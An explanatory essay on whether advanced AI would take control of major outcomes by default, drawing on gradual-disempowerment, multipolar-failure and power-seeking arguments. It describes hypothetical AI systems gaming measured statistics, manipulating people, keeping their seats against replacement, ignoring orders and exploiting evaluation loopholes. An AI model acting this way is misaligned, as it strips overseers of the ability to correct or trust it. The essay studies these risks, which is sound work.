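# Would advanced AI come to control major outcomes if no one planned against it?

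## What it would mean for AI to control major outcomes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write drafts, make forecasts and recommendations, and act on behalf of companies, governments and individuals. AI researchers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether such systems will come to determine the major outcomes in economies, politics and culture if nobody tries to prevent it. Some expect they will. Others expect power to concentrate among the few people who own or direct the systems, and still others expect courts, elections and markets to keep power about as widely shared as it is today. Some writers think control by AI could be acceptable. These groups often talk past each other, partly because "control" can mean several things.

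In September 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a seat on its board of directors. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent director with voting rights that analyses regulations and the board's own decisions back to 2008. According to the fund's *Annual Report 2025*, SKAI had taken part in six board meetings. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* describes a plan for 70% of management decisions to involve AI within two years. "Involve" could mean anything from editing a memo to casting the deciding vote.

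SKAI's one vote does not give it control of the fund. But suppose that after a few good years the human directors notice that SKAI's recommendations beat their own, and they start to adopt every one of them. The minutes would still record each decision as the board's, but it would be unclear whether the directors or SKAI controlled the fund.

### Who decides, who can undo it, and who benefits

One way to define control is by who makes the choice. Legally the directors do, but in practice SKAI does, since nothing the directors think changes the outcome. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale for this from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At one end, a system carries out literal orders. Further along, it applies common sense to them, and then it models what the person giving the order wants.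 At the far end, it acts on what it believes people would approve, without waiting for a command. A system that the board always obeys is close to that far end, even though the directors still sign every resolution.

Another answer is that control belongs to whoever could undo the choice. "Control" should therefore mean the ability to determine an outcome and change it later, as distinct from the formal right to do so. Delegation then means letting a system decide while a person or organisation can still take the decision back. The directors have delegated if they could dismiss SKAI tomorrow and run the fund with their own staff. But if the analysts have left and only SKAI can make sense of the accounts, the directors keep the formal right to dismiss it without the practical ability to do so. The minutes would be the same in both cases, so a record of votes cannot show whether the directors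 still have control. A better test is to overrule the system occasionally and see whether the fund can carry out what the directors chose.

AI researchers discuss whose interests the result serves in terms of alignment, the degree to which a system does what the people it is meant to serve want. Uuk and colleagues define alignment relative to a particular party. This matters because SKAI could be aligned to the directors, the government, the firm that built it or the citizens whose wealth the fund manages. They add that alignment to the developer is enough for the developer to be able to control a system, but it isn't necessary, because safeguards might hold a misaligned system in check.

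Four imagined versions of the fund show how the answers come apart:

| Arrangement | Who decides in practice | Who could reverse it | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors consult SKAI and often overrule it | Directors | Directors | The state, as owner |
| Directors always follow SKAI but could manage without it | SKAI | Directors | The state |
| Directors always follow SKAI and could not manage without it | SKAI | Nobody | The state, for as long as SKAI's aims match the state's |
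| A minister secretly sets SKAI's instructions | SKAI, on the minister's terms | The minister | The minister |

The answers also depend on whose control is in question. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that any claim about control must specify who has it and at what level. The directors might lose control over which contractor repairs a pipeline but keep control over whether to sell the pipeline company. An ordinary Kazakh citizen may never have had control over either decision. The paper also points out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence can no longer do its job, even though no AI has replaced the judge.

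### What "by default" leaves out

The phrase "by default" is just as confusing. Its more useful meaning is what happens if nobody adopts measures aimed at preventing AI from controlling major outcomes, while ordinary laws, markets and habits continue. Taken literally, it could also mean a world with no policy at all, but no actual country is like that, since directors already answer to company law, auditors and owners who can sack them. The default therefore includes a liability rule that predates AI, but not a ban on AI votes in boardrooms passed out of fear that people will lose control. Many things fall in between, especially the work developers do to make AI dependable because customers would not buy it otherwise.

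The meaning of some well-known numbers depends on that middle ground. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from "current longtermists" (people who act now for the sake of the far future). He still expected ordinary AI researchers to fix problems as evidence of them emerged. People have also quoted the figure as the chance that AI would be safe "without additional intervention", which leaves out his reliance on those researchers.

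Shah, who now heads safety and alignment work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that no particularly compelling argument shows AI systems ending up by default with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. Wiblin presented this as a minority view among people who work on AI safety. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay, describes a "baseline scenario" in which people voluntarily grant AI systems more and more power until those systems control the future. This forecast barely conflicts with Shah's because it doesn't depend on AI having the wrong goals. The essay assumes that developers have solved alignment to a given user, and it still predicts that people will lose control.

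A third idea comes from Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Such a future could arrive despite many laws and policies, even some aimed at preventing it, if none were strong enough to stop the competition.

### The argument in five steps

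Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a page on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, give the expectation of AI control its most compact form:

1. AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. Most decisions therefore go to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems also acquire decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations.
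4. Once AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. A future that people do not control will be bad by their own values.

Grace, Young and Hart note that the argument may also work if AI is merely cheaper or faster, rather than wiser, which is a much easier condition to meet. For example, a fund might let SKAI decide simply because a committee takes three weeks.

The argument shifts its sense of "control" from who makes decisions to who could reverse them, and then to whose interests they serve. Each step needs its own support. For example, the directors lose nothing by handing SKAI every decision if they can take any of them back. The claim about manipulation is one way to get from SKAI making the decisions to the directors being unable to take them back. Grace, Young and Hart quote an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits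 a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell applicants who mean well from those who merely interview well, so the power to hire and fire gives the child very little control.

The same page objects that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions in carrying out their will. People who use a route planner, for example, don't feel ruled by it. This is a good objection for products whose results the owner can judge, made by a company the owner can drop. It is much less clear whether it applies to a system that manages the whole fund and whose mistakes might take ten years to show.

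The main positions on AI control differ over which steps of this argument they rely on or reject. Writers who expect gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small handovers without a seizure of power, accept that decisions will flow to AI. They do not need the manipulation step, because they think competition will put anyone who takes decisions back at too great a disadvantage. Those who fear power-seeking, in which a system acts to gain resources or influence beyond what its task involved, focus almost entirely on decisions that nobody handed over. A third group denies that people in general lose control, because it expects the owners of the systems to keep it while everyone else loses it. Defenders of existing institutions doubt that the most consequential decisions will go to AI, or that people who hand them over will be unable to take them back. Those who find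 control by AI acceptable can accept every step except the last, the claim that the resulting future must be bad. All of these positions are compatible with AI becoming more competent.

### Losing control, dying out and being unable to recover

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines loss of control as any scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition, which is in wide official use, includes scenarios in which nobody dies, although public discussion tends to equate loss of control with human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same definition and notes that even the cases where regaining control is impossible range from dystopias to the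 complete marginalisation of humanity. The definition excludes a dictator whose AI obeys him perfectly, because someone still controls the AI, although most of his subjects would have lost whatever influence they had.

Uuk and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose control to AI. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust until oversight becomes impractical. In active loss of control, AI systems work around human oversight or resist it. The philosopher Adam Bales, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, describes three kinds of human disempowerment: AI systems may exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or simply play the key role in determining humanity's future. The third kind involves no hostility and may cause people no discomfort.

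*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three possible endpoints. Extinction means no living human remains. Irreversible collapse leaves survivors who can never regain the capacity for a viable human civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may still be healthy and prosperous. Each is an existential catastrophe, the usual term for extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

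The clause about getting influence back requires the most proof. Sienicki and Sienicki state explicitly that delegation, dependence and even a finite interruption of control all fall short of permanent disempowerment. Showing that no later election, lawsuit, strike or rival technology could restore people's influence is much harder than showing that they have little of it at some date.

Their treatment of probability exposes a gap that is easy to miss. Write $E$ for any of the three endpoints and $C$ for a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI. Then

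$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap \text{not } C).$$

The first term covers disasters that end in an existential outcome. The second covers existential outcomes that occur without such a disaster, such as a slow handover that becomes permanent. Anyone who estimates only the risk of an AI disaster is in effect assuming the second term is zero.

### An old worry

The idea of a slow machine takeover came first. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter to The Press in Christchurch under the name Cellarius. In *Darwin Among the Machines* he predicted that machines would hold "the real supremacy over the world" and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. Machines would treat people kindly because they needed people to build and mend them, and people would probably be better off than before. Machines would gain this supremacy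 as people came to depend on them, with more men each day spending their lives tending them. Butler's remedy, which he may have meant somewhat ironically, was to destroy every machine at once. He argued that if people could no longer reverse their dependence this way, they were already slaves and "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, took up the idea in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, published after his death. He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) for this, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that the machines in the novel never take control, because the inhabitants destroy them first.

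The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines could escape human control by acting too fast, even if they don't outthink people in general. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he described checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he argued against the assumption that people can always intervene in a machine they have made. People may eventually understand anything a machine does, but their criticism may come long after it could have helped. An off switch is little use to people who don't know when to press it, and Wiener compared this to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because his limbs send back no sense of position. He also returned to Butler through the example of the clever Greek slave who must often have steered his less intelligent Roman master. SKAI is in roughly the same position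 as the slave, who had no authority at all, though its formal role is less starkly subordinate.

### What AI could do by December 2026

Wiener's example was a checkers program. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, and that leading systems had reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. By December 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of their research. More than a billion people used it. Testing such systems before release had already become harder by February. Bengio and colleagues found that models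 more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.

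## The case that competition hands control to AI step by step

The directors of Samruk-Kazyna could keep overruling SKAI for years without losing the fund, since no rival can take Kazakhstan's state companies from them for being slow. Most businesses have no such protection. A shop that waits three days for a manager to approve each price change will lose customers to one whose software changes prices every hour. Several AI researchers think this competitive pressure is enough to take control of major outcomes away from people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks and none seeks power.

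The argument has three steps. Competition leads people to hand decisions to AI, even though few want the overall result. People then lose influence, because much of their influence came from doing the work. Finally, governments, markets and culture fail to correct one another, because all three depend less and less on people.

### Why people hand over decisions when few want the result

The rise of agriculture, Assadi's example of an "evolutionary" change, shows how competition can take a choice away from people. Farming yielded more food from a piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies supported more people and tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared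 Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that nobody chose it, so it wasn't really a mistake. Even a band that foresaw the result and refused to farm could not have stopped everyone else from farming.

The same thing can happen in a market. Take an invented industry in which half the firms, by sales, require a person to approve every important decision, and the other half let AI systems decide. Suppose approval slows things down so much that the first group grows 5% a year and the second 15%. After $t$ years, the firms that kept approval have a market share of

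$$s(t) = \frac{1.05^t}{1.05^t + 1.15^t}.$$

After 20 years, the firms that require human approval make up about 14% of the total, though no firm has gone bankrupt or changed its policy. The firms with human approval have grown to about 2.7 times their original size, but the others have grown to more than 16 times theirs.

The result depends heavily on how much human approval costs. The table keeps the first group's growth at 5% and varies the second group's.

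| Growth of firms without human approval | Share of firms with approval after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 48% | 45% | 41% |
| 10% a year | 39% | 28% | 13% |
| 15% a year | 29% | 14% | 3% |

The example assumes that the gap in growth lasts for decades and that both groups can sell everything they make. It also assumes that customers won't pay extra for human judgement, that courts and insurers don't charge the faster firms for mistakes a person would have caught, and that no government requires approval. Approval is all or nothing in the example, whereas a real firm could have people check the few decisions that matter most and lose very little speed, which would put the firm in the top row of the table. The example also leaves out how managers would react to seeing their market share fall. Many would drop the approval rule long before year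 20, which would speed up the change.

Market share shows who makes the decisions, not who could reverse them. The owners of the faster firms could bring back human approval whenever they liked, but any firm that did so alone would go back to growing at 5%.

Assadi names three conditions that could stop such a process: a world government, strong coordination among many independent actors, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

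A world government could ban a practice that gives its users an edge. None has ever existed, but Assadi thinks one could form voluntarily or through conquest, for example if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. But a world government could also become a global tyranny, which could be worse than the problem it was meant to solve, because its subjects would have no outside world where they could see that people can live differently.

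People can coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Human approval is harder to police than a fishing spot, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a manager weighed a decision or just clicked "accept". Assadi considers technical help, such as robots that rival states build together to enforce a treaty, but he also describes a 2015 programming contest that shows why this is difficult. Entrants had to write code for nuclear inspections that cheated but looked honest to expert judges. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

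*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the competition argument to armed forces. Commanders who compare human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper AI systems will want to replace the operators, and refusing may look irresponsible. The paper proposes that each country insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. Complying may slow an adversary's forces, but it could leave both sides safer than if neither controlled its own weapons.

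People with a strong enough defensive advantage can fall behind their competitors and still live as they like. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers did not yet have ships that could reach them. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. Similarly, a country that fell behind economically because it kept people in charge might not have to give in to its competitors.

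Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum probability. Write $W$ for a world government, $C$ for strong coordination and $D$ for a strong defensive advantage. Then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \geq P(\text{no } W) \cdot P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } W) \cdot P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } C).$$

Someone who put the three factors at 70%, 60% and 50% would get a minimum of 21%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. The formula also depends heavily on the premise that competition is bound to produce an unchosen future if all three conditions are absent. Even with that premise, a sceptic who isn't sure of any one condition, but gives each a 78% chance of arising if the earlier ones fail, gets a minimum of only about 1%.

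Many practices that look like competitive handicaps survive today. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more tightly than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. He suspects this freedom from competitive pressure is temporary. Technology now changes too fast for competition to eliminate the institutions poorly suited to it, and many people have more income than they need to survive. If growth and invention eventually slow down, competitive pressure could return. This makes his argument stronger for the distant future than for the next few decades, when more depends on how big an advantage firms and states get from dropping human approval. He also thinks advanced AI could help humanity choose its future, because systems whose goals never drift could carry out a decision indefinitely.

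### Why influence goes with the work

A 14% market share would matter much less if people kept their influence in some other way, for instance by owning the faster firms or voting on how to tax them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these other kinds of influence depend on people's work more than they appear to. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
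2. People keep these systems that way explicitly, through acts like voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
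5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If several of them drift at once, people will probably end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme they could no longer feed or protect themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Explicit influence is easy to see, but people also have implicit influence because institutions need their work and cooperation. A soldier who might desert and a nurse who might quit both have some, even if neither ever complains. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocides, but they still needed people to run things, and governments that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed.

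The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which is hard to test because nobody has seen a modern country stop needing its population. The closest cases may be oil-funded states, which rely less on taxing their citizens and, according to Kulveit and colleagues, can act more independently of them.

#### The economy

People's economic influence depends largely on wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and customers usually have money because someone pays them to work too. If AI does the work instead, by default most of this money no longer goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers would have bought.

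Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the complex tasks as well. Employers can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power it runs on, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. People may also give up on a skill before AI can fully replace it. If students expect software to read X-rays by the time they graduate, fewer will train as radiologists, and a few years later hospitals will need the software because they have too few radiologists.

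Rising wages would not show that workers are safe, because a country's wages could rise for a decade just before its workers lost their bargaining power. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. Similarly, the firms with human approval in the invented industry grew steadily while their share shrank. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs. AI businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies might stop maintaining supply chains that served only people. People might struggle to pay for food even if other things, such as endless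 entertainment in virtual worlds, were very cheap.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds an earlier stage. Before people compete with AI systems that work alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Suppose such a team works faster than an unaided person, but its output reflects the assistant's habits more than the person's values. Employers would still prefer the team. Work could then drift away from what people value, and employment statistics would not show the change because every job would still have a person in it.

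#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They treat ideas as competing to spread, somewhat as organisms do. Recipes and currencies spread because they helped the people who used them. Harmful ideas spread too, but one that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community failed. This protection was far from perfect, and it depended on ideas needing people to survive and spread.

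AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, so an idea could spread because they reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits anyone. The paper's example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, behave similarly. The harm was small, and much of the the spread came from people who found Sydney fascinating. The example is therefore only weak evidence that culture can stop depending on human selection, but it does show that a pattern can pass from one company's AI to another's.

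Relative disempowerment in culture might resemble the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate traditional art and share cultural knowledge more widely, but their cultures remain marginal within the states they live in. Human culture could similarly thrive while AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems would make culture mainly for each other, and people could not understand it. Ideologies hostile to people could also survive much longer, because they would no longer need human followers.

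*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and makes culture the starting point of the process. It argues that people form their values through culture and use those values to judge governments and markets, so a distorted culture leads to bad politics, then to bad economic rules, and then to more AI. As evidence, the paper says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only a 2014 essay for this. This order is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require it. The same process could start in the economy, with a wave of job losses.

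#### The state

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued to Wiblin that democracy spread mostly because of competition between countries, and that moral progress had little to do with it. On his account, a country became more productive and harder to defeat in war if it schooled ordinary people and gave them a say in government. If AI supplies the soldiers and the productivity, the same competition could favour governments that don't educate or empower their citizens. This is probably the most original part of the case, because it uses competition to explain both why people gained power and why they might lose it.

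Kulveit and colleagues look at three things the state needs from its citizens: tax revenue, police and soldiers, and people to apply the law. A government that relies on taxes from skilled workers has reason to keep them educated and productive, and it loses much of that reason if AI companies bring in most of the revenue. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the population it recruits from risks a coup. An automated force removes that risk, and AI surveillance may let a government stop a protest before it begins. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules. If AI systems draft and interpret the rules instead, the law may become so complicated that citizens can't use it without AI help.

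Governments still have ordinary reasons to automate. AI officials would be cheaper in the long run and process cases faster. If the government can control them, they also won't take bribes or build a power base of their own. Countries that rely on people for defence or economic planning could fall behind those that don't. Albania has already appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister, which *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup* lists among the warning signs. Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens with online services, and its new title is little indication of how much it decides.

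Under relative disempowerment, public services might be excellent and crime low. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and votes would change little. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival and treat people as a security risk. The argument about force is a weaker case for control by AI than the other two, because an army that never refuses an order gives great power to whoever gives the orders, and that could be a person.

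### Why the systems fail to correct one another

The common answers to this argument sound reasonable individually, but each relies on a system that is also coming to need people less. If workers lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and share out the money. If the state stops responding to citizens, voters and the press can force it to. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a February 2025 follow-up, the paper's lead author, Jan Kulveit, compares this reasoning to a shell game, in which people move the job of protecting human influence from the economy to the state, then to culture, and then back to the economy.

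A shared cause can make safeguards much more likely to fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of failing to protect people. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. If one cause drives all of them, that chance could be as high as 20%. Kulveit's critics would therefore need to show that at least one safeguard doesn't weaken as institutions stop needing human work.

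Kulveit and colleagues also point out that when the economy, the state and culture influence one another, the effect can harm people as easily as help them. Tobacco companies spent money for decades to sway government policy and public attitudes. States have used their power over the economy to seize property, and cultural movements have justified discrimination in law and employment. A company that saves money by replacing its staff with AI has the motive and the means to lobby against rules that would protect those jobs.

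Even a well-meant remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose wages have collapsed and a government taxes AI companies to pay every adult a monthly income. People could afford coffee again, but the state would have a new hold over them, because they would depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their taxes. A minister who wanted to punish a troublesome region could delay its payments, and the people there would have no taxes to withhold and no jobs to strike from.

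Dependence on the state doesn't always make people politically weak. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money, yet they are among the voters politicians fear most. Proponents of the argument could reply that pensioners live among working relatives whom the state still needs. The example of pensioners alone doesn't show whether voters would keep their influence in a country where almost nobody's work was needed.

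Other remedies have the same problem. A state that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they see and read. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more responsive, but also more vulnerable if AI-made culture has distorted their beliefs.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures against this, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems can own and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They also suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests as quickly as other AI systems act. But a rule that limits AI's influence usually sacrifices some of AI's benefits, and the more it sacrifices, the more a company gains by getting around it. If only some countries adopt such rules, the strongest economies may end up being the ones where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues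 write that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, which is a weaker claim than saying no plan could work.

It is also unclear how the loss of control would become permanent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave one answer on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once AI systems are doing most of what happens in the world, almost everyone acting in it, counting the AI systems, will oppose rolling the changes back. Their opposition would be a strong obstacle, but the argument assumes that the AI systems would resist new instructions instead of accepting them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that these scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence.

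### Christiano's and Critch's scenarios

Christiano had described a similar future in *What failure looks like* (2019), which gives a reason people might not notice it happening. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can learn by experiment how to reduce the number of reported crimes, but hiding failures or discouraging complaints also lowers that number, and actual crime prevention is harder to measure. Machine learning lets institutions try far more strategies, so it widens the gap between what they can measure and what people want. Christiano expects that companies will eventually profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and that advisers will trick investors into thinking their money is changing the world.

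Competition alone does not explain why people might miss the warning signs. Everyone in the invented industry can see the firms that still require human approval losing ground, but in Christiano's scenario, AI systems have learned to improve the statistics people would rely on for warning. People get richer for a while, and even experts disagree in good faith about whether things are going well. Some countries may try to slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily.

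Christiano also describes how a gradual loss of control could end suddenly. Some AI systems might behave well only while doing so wins them influence. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures that people can't recover from because they depend on too many machines. People could also lose control without visible destruction. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. This part of his scenario requires AI systems that seek power, an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues don't make.

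*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, centers on a story about a "production web" of automated companies. Software takes over the work of managers, and companies that use it outpace those that don't. They begin to trade mostly with each other and switch to digital currencies to avoid waiting for banks. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that courts, which judge monopolies by whether consumers suffer, find nothing to object to. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, and humanity dies out.

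Critch then retells the story with the parts rearranged. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the others have to follow or fall behind. The ending stays the same, which Critch compares to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a window, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up. Shutting down or correcting one company would change very little, because another would take its place. He therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as improving individual AI systems.

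In one of his shorter stories, two countries build AI systems to detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people give the order, but they have public instructions to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. Human approval is a safeguard only if the person has enough information and freedom to say no. The firms in the invented industry that required human approval might have had less control than their rulebooks suggested.

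Critch wrote every version of these stories, so their shared ending is not evidence that the world would end up the same way. But he does take the outcome seriously as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues quote him in 2024 as seeing an additional 50% chance that, after AI reaches human-level general ability, humanity gradually gives up control in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement, and it is far more pessimistic than the growth example could support.

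The production web also leaves it unclear why an AI well aligned with its company's shareholders would let them run out of oxygen, since such a system would put great effort into securing their air. One possible explanation is that boards check on their automated chief executives less and less often. Each check improves the decisions a little but takes time, so a board under pressure from faster rivals may ask for fewer. The system does as the board asks, but its decisions drift from what the board would have wanted with more time to think. This explains a gradual loss of influence fairly well, but it explains extinction much less well, because a board that could see its air running out would have every reason to start checking again.

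Much of the disagreement is about whether aligned AI would solve the problem by itself. A truthful and very capable adviser could warn its owners that they were all heading for an outcome none of them wanted, and help them negotiate a way to avoid it. Duvenaud accepts that this might be enough, but he worries that races to the bottom will remain hard to avoid because competition happens at so many levels. A treaty between two governments doesn't stop companies, departments and individuals from competing inside each country. Kulveit, in his follow-up, doubts that most people would have such an adviser. The most capable systems will probably come from large companies and governments, and by then weaker AI will already have changed those institutions' goals.

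This reply explains how most people could lose control, but not why the people at the top would lose it too. Tom Davidson raises this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asking why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would compete so hard that they gave up their own power.

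## The case that misaligned AI takes control for itself

One answer to Davidson is that AI systems could take power from the people at the top without those people ever giving it up. On this view, the danger comes from systems whose aims differ from what their developers intended. Such systems would gain influence because it helps with almost any aim.

Suppose engineers trained SKAI to raise the fund's reported value, and it could plan years ahead. Directors who meant to replace it would be obstacles to that aim, as would an auditor who marked down its favourite assets. Nobody would have told SKAI to keep its seat or influence the choice of auditor, but plans that included those steps would score better than plans that didn't. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring money, are useful for a very wide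 range of final goals.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known version of the argument is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
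| People can afford to build the relevant kind of AI | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
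| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first premise concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world good enough to predict what gaining power would do for them. Carlsmith thought people would have strong incentives to build them because many valuable jobs involve planning. He doubted this mainly because collections of specialised tools might do those jobs just as well.

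Carlsmith was much less sure about the third premise. Developers only need a system to behave well in the situations it actually meets, not in every physically possible one. They can also restrict what a system can access, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems before release. But when a system is very profitable, a company might be tempted to overestimate its ability to control it.

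The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. He still gave the premise a 65% probability, because many companies and governments would make the decisions and the least careful would pressure the rest.

That damage is still a big step away from the disempowerment of everyone. After a serious accident, governments could ban products or sign treaties, much as nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power. Carlsmith thought these responses could fail if AI improved too quickly, or if using safe methods made careful developers fall behind. He spent little time on the last premise. He accepted that people might one day rightly choose to share power with AI, but he wanted them to choose deliberately.

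Carlsmith's total was about 5% in April 2021, and he raised it to above 10% in May 2022. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A long chain of premises can also make the total artificially low, because people rarely give any single step a very high probability. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and got about 5% again, though he admitted that he was used to his earlier numbers by then.

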